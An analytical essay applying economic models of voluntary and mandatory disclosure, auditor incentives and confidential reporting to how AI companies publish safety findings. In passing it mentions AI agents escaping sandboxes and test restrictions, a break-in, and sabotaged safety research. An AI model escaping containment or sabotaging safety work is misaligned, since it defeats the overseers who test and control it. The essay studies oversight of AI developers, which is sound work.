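Suppose five firms sell products worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100, and buyers can't tell which is which. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay the average, $60. The $80 and $100 firms can get more by proving their quality, so they disclose it. Buyers then know that a silent firm's product is worth $60 at most, and they offer the average of the remaining three, $40. The $60 firm now gains by disclosing too. That lowers the average to $30, so the $40 firm also discloses. Only the $20 firm stays silent, and buyers can infer what its product is worth.

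*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that this works even with a single seller whom buyers will never meet again. If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer assumes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result with a salesman who can hide facts but can't lie. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

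A buyer like this would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August risk report as a figure just under two, which is close to what the private version contained.

Grossman limits the result to truthful statements that anyone can easily check after the sale. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" doesn't count, because nobody has defined "best". Most of the safety claims Chaudhury audited would fail for similar reasons. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do.

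Grossman suggests a warranty when buyers can't check quality. A car buyer can't inspect the engineering but can easily tell when the car breaks down, so buyers will suspect that a seller who won't fully cover breakdowns expects them. Warranties don't help much with catastrophic risks from AI, because the victims might not be customers and the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

### What lets a firm stay silent

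Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed in 1983 that the unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. Suppose proof costs each of the five firms $15. The $60 firm still discloses, because it keeps $45 instead of the $40 it would get by staying silent. But the $40 firm would keep only $25, less than the $30 buyers pay for a silent firm, so it stays silent, as does the worst firm. If proof cost $25, the $60 firm would stay silent too.

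For an AI company, the main risk of disclosure is what competitors and attackers could learn. Anthropic cited the risk from competitors when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can't safely treat such a redaction as a sign of bad news, because a company with good news about its research methods would also want to keep it from competitors.

Silence is also safer when the audience doesn't know whether the firm has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye, another accounting researcher, analysed this case in 1985. Suppose only half of all firms have tested their products, and an untested product is worth $60 on average. A silent firm may then be hiding a bad result or may have no result. Buyers pay about $51 for a silent firm's product, so firms that know theirs is worth $20 or $40 keep quiet, because buyers can't tell them from firms that never tested.

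AI companies can benefit from the same doubt. When a card doesn't mention automated AI research, readers can't tell whether the company skipped the test or disliked the result. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a certifier interested only in profit would deliberately create this doubt by giving information to only some sellers. A regulator who wanted transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers took. For AI, this suggests that a fairly rough test of every developer could reveal more than a precise test of two or three volunteers.

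The theory also assumes that audiences are more sceptical of silence than they often are. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many of the players on the receiving end weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports rarely get that feedback, because they usually don't find out about a danger that a company has successfully hidden.

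Even a sceptical reader has limited time. Milgrom found that when a salesman has many facts but the buyer can absorb only a few, the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The executive summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, for example, left out the figures on sabotaged safety research. Milgrom's buyer would assume that everything missing from the summary was at least as bad as the worst thing in it, but few real readers make that assumption.

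A company can also choose a test that reveals little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Capability thresholds often work like pass/fail tests. Readers who learn only that a model is below "High" can't tell how far below it is. DeMarzo and colleagues propose a higher standard, set by someone other than the seller.

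All of these models assume that bad news lowers what buyers will pay, but bad news about AI sometimes raises it. An AI system that can break into a hardened network worries the public, but it may attract customers who want one that is very good at programming. An agent that escapes its sandbox worries both the public and customers. Companies should therefore be more willing to disclose dangerous abilities than failures of control. OpenAI's record fits this prediction. It announced Astra's "Critical" rating itself, but its first statement about the Hugging Face breach did not mention the earlier warnings that agents were escaping their restrictions. Anthropic's admissions about how it trained Mythos 5 don't fit, because they concerned failures of control that the company could probably have kept to itself.

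### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law that requires firms to disclose their test results can discourage them from testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that this can happen even if testing is free. Without such a law, buyers treat silence as a sign of bad results, because they know the firm could have tested at no cost. The firm therefore tests and publishes. With the law, buyers believe a firm that says it has no results, because it would have had to publish any it had. The firm may then prefer not to test.

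Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examined the more realistic case in which testing costs money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $2 million and is equally likely to go well or badly. Publishing a good result adds $10 million to profits, and publishing a bad one removes $9 million. The expected value of testing is then

voluntary disclosure: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = $3 million

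mandatory disclosure: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9 − 2 = −$1.5 million

Firms are more willing to run a test when they can withhold a bad result than when they must publish it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much testing a duty to publish discourages.

In this model, society gains from voluntary disclosure because firms test more and so publish good news more often, but they still hide bad news. That can be a fair tradeoff for someone choosing a lawnmower, but it does not reveal dangers, so the model is a weak argument for leaving AI companies alone. Under a legal duty to disclose, some firms still test, and they must publish whatever they find.

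Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out one important benefit of private testing. Firms in the model use the results only to set prices and decide what to publish, but an AI company that discovers a danger can also add safeguards or cancel a release. If a disclosure law deterred the company from looking for dangers, the public would lose that protection as well as the information.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they find. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. AI companies are in that position, because their staff use a model for weeks before the formal tests and may have a good idea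 which tests would go badly.

Heavier penalties may not help either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* finds that when sellers must compensate buyers for information they withheld, higher damages can make sellers disclose less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product they know little about, which makes withholding information more profitable. This effect probably doesn't apply to California's or Europe's AI laws, whose fines go to governments instead of customers.

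AI companies have to measure coding and reasoning ability to sell their products, and those measurements also reveal a good deal about hacking ability. Companies that fear bad results seem more likely to skip work with no commercial use, such as trials of whether a model helps novices with biology, or searches of old transcripts for break-ins. Leading companies had skipped such trials on their flagship models, and Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's admission, but cost and inattention could explain both as easily as fear of what they would find.

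A government can require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell note that this would solve the problem if regulators knew exactly what to require, but they usually don't. American rules require manufacturers to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but not to test it for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A required test for AI could easily be just as incomplete, and a model that passed would look safer than anyone had shown it to be.

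### When rivals bring out the truth

Courts rely on opposing sides to bring out the facts, and competition between AI companies might do the same. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary if the person deciding is sophisticated and well informed. If that person is neither, competition is not generally sufficient. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Milgrom and Roberts's analysis shows that all the facts come out when, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known and can prove it.

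A developer meets this condition when its model is safe. When a company's model is unusually dangerous, its competitors might want the public to know, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did criticise xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card. But they couldn't have proved anything about a model that xAI ran only internally.

The condition fails most badly when every company has the same problem. If every leading developer's agents sometimes escape from tests, no developer gains much by saying so, and one that accuses another invites questions about itself. OpenAI called the problem industry-wide when California sued it, but its competitors had little reason to volunteer that.

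Someone outside the industry has to want the bad news known and be able to get proof of it. State prosecutors have the motive and can demand documents, but they need to know what to ask for. Independent assessors often do, but they depend on the companies' goodwill for access. A randomised trial in India offers some evidence of what happens when auditors no longer need that goodwill.

### The auditor trial in Gujarat

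Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The state added safeguards, including a three-year limit on how long an audit firm can serve one plant, and it can strike off auditors who file false reports. Even so, the system was widely seen as ineffective. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

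*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers persuaded a regulator to change the audit terms for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

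At plants that still chose their own auditors, only 7% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust were above the legal limit. When the colleges measured the same pollutants at those plants, 59% of readings were above it. The auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of their readings.

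The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't fully explain the improvement.

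Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the lottery, the central fund, the repeat visits or the higher pay. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. The changes made the reports more truthful but didn't make plants more likely to submit an audit. About 70% did so in the first year under the new terms, compared with 74% under the old ones.

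The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Two competent teams measuring soot from the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar results, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. A second tester might get a different result because they wrote a better scaffold. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, so assigning them by lottery was practical. Very few organisations can assess a leading AI company, and each would need security clearance from the company it was assigned to.

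Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR and Transluce take no fee, so a central fund would not remove a financial incentive to be lenient. Their incentive comes from wanting to be given access again, and a lottery for access would address that more directly than changing who pays. There is also no evidence that AI assessors invent results, as Gujarat's auditors did. The bias that METR and others have described affects wording and omissions, which a second team would find harder to measure than a false reading.

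Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and had cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the trial. This may be why more accurate reporting led to less pollution. If assessors of AI companies reported more candidly but no authority could act on what they found, the companies would have less reason to change.

### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight hit a mountain while approaching to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

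The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports in a database that anyone can search. A pilot who files within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

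That total shows that people will report their own mistakes on a large scale if it is safe to do so. It doesn't show what share of their mistakes they report, because nobody knows how many there are. No trial has compared the scheme with a harsher one.

The pilots' reporting scheme would be hard to copy for AI companies. Removing names works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. With only six or seven leading AI developers, readers could often identify the company from the facts alone. Removing enough detail to prevent that might leave something like California's anonymised totals, which don't help anyone fix problems. A waived fine would also mean less to a company than to a pilot, because the company has more to fear from customers, investors and lawsuits, and a regulator can't protect it from those.

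Pilots also know that others may report them. A controller may have seen the mistake on radar, and filing first takes little effort and protects them if the controller reports it. A company that finds a dangerous ability in an internal test may be the only one that knows about it. Immunity gives the company little reason to disclose the finding unless an assessor, an employee or a court might reveal it anyway. Anthropic's disclosure of its January break-in fits this pattern, because METR was due to receive the records.

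The scheme might work better for individual employees. A researcher who noticed an agent escaping could file a report with a technical body that had no power to punish the company, much as pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA. California's protections for employees don't yet include such a channel.

### What a clean report is worth

When a report contains no bad news, how much it should reassure readers depends on how likely the author was to find a danger and how likely they were to report it once found. These are two of the three factors in the measure of reliability set out earlier.

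The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The company would find it 60% of the time and report 70% of what it found, so a real danger would appear in its report 42% of the time. If nobody raises false alarms, the chance that the danger exists despite a clean report is

0.2 × (1 − 0.42) / [0.2 × (1 − 0.42) + 0.8] = 0.116 / 0.916 ≈ 12.7%

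The report lowers the estimated risk by a little over a third. If an outside assessor would find the danger 85% of the time and report 90% of its findings, a clean report from that assessor would leave an estimated risk of only 5.5%.

If the company can redact the assessor's report, the report may lose its advantage over the company's own. Suppose redactions cut the share of findings that reach the public from 90% to 50%. The chance of danger after a clean report is then 12.6%, almost the same as after a clean report from the company, even though the assessor is much better at finding dangers. Readers who didn't know about the redactions would still put the risk at 5.5%. They would have been better off with the company's own report, because they could have allowed for the company's interests.

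Some companies publish no report. Suppose that half of all companies test for a danger, and that the testers all publish except those that find the danger and decide to hide it. A company's silence then raises the estimated chance of danger only from 20% to about 23%, since most silent companies haven't tested. If 95% of companies test, the same silence raises it to about 52%. It follows, as the reverse of Dye's result, that a law making testing nearly universal would make silence alarming even if it didn't make companies more honest.

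### Incentives as models become more capable

A company that cares only about money will withhold a finding if

G > p × L

where G is what it gains by withholding the finding, p is the chance that someone exposes it, and L is what the company then loses. With a gain of $100 million and a loss of $400 million, any chance of exposure above 25% is enough to deter it.

G plausibly grows as models improve. If the risk is higher, an accurate report will be more alarming, and governments will be more willing to stop a release or slow a company down. A delay of a few months also hurts the company more when competitors are close to a decisive advantage. If G rose to $500 million while L stayed at $400 million, even certain exposure wouldn't deter the company. Fines of $1 million, like those in California, make almost no difference.

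Companies might also become less candid without deciding to hide anything. Employees who believe in their work and would lose a lot from a delay may sincerely accept weak evidence that a model is safe. As research speeds up, staff will have less time to notice such errors, and more of the evidence will concern methods that a company wants to keep from competitors.

But more capable models also attract more scrutiny, which raises p and L. Governments, insurers and rival companies have stronger reasons to look for problems, and AI can help them read far more records than people could. A company's own staff may also be more willing to speak up when they think lives are at stake. As more people rely on safety reports, companies have more reason to spend money on doing them well.

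Both sides of the argument have some support so far. METR's access improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, but Anthropic redacted much more of the evidence. Outside assessors are learning more, while the public may be seeing a smaller share of what they learn. In terms of the inequality, the chance that an assessor discovers a problem has risen much more clearly than the chance that the public hears of it, and a company has more to lose when the public finds out.

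If critics give a company worse publicity for publishing a flawed report than for publishing nothing, companies have a reason to publish less. Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally trained on its models' chain of thought, and it deserved criticism for the mistake. But companies that have never mentioned the subject may have made the same mistake more often, and critics could ask them to check.
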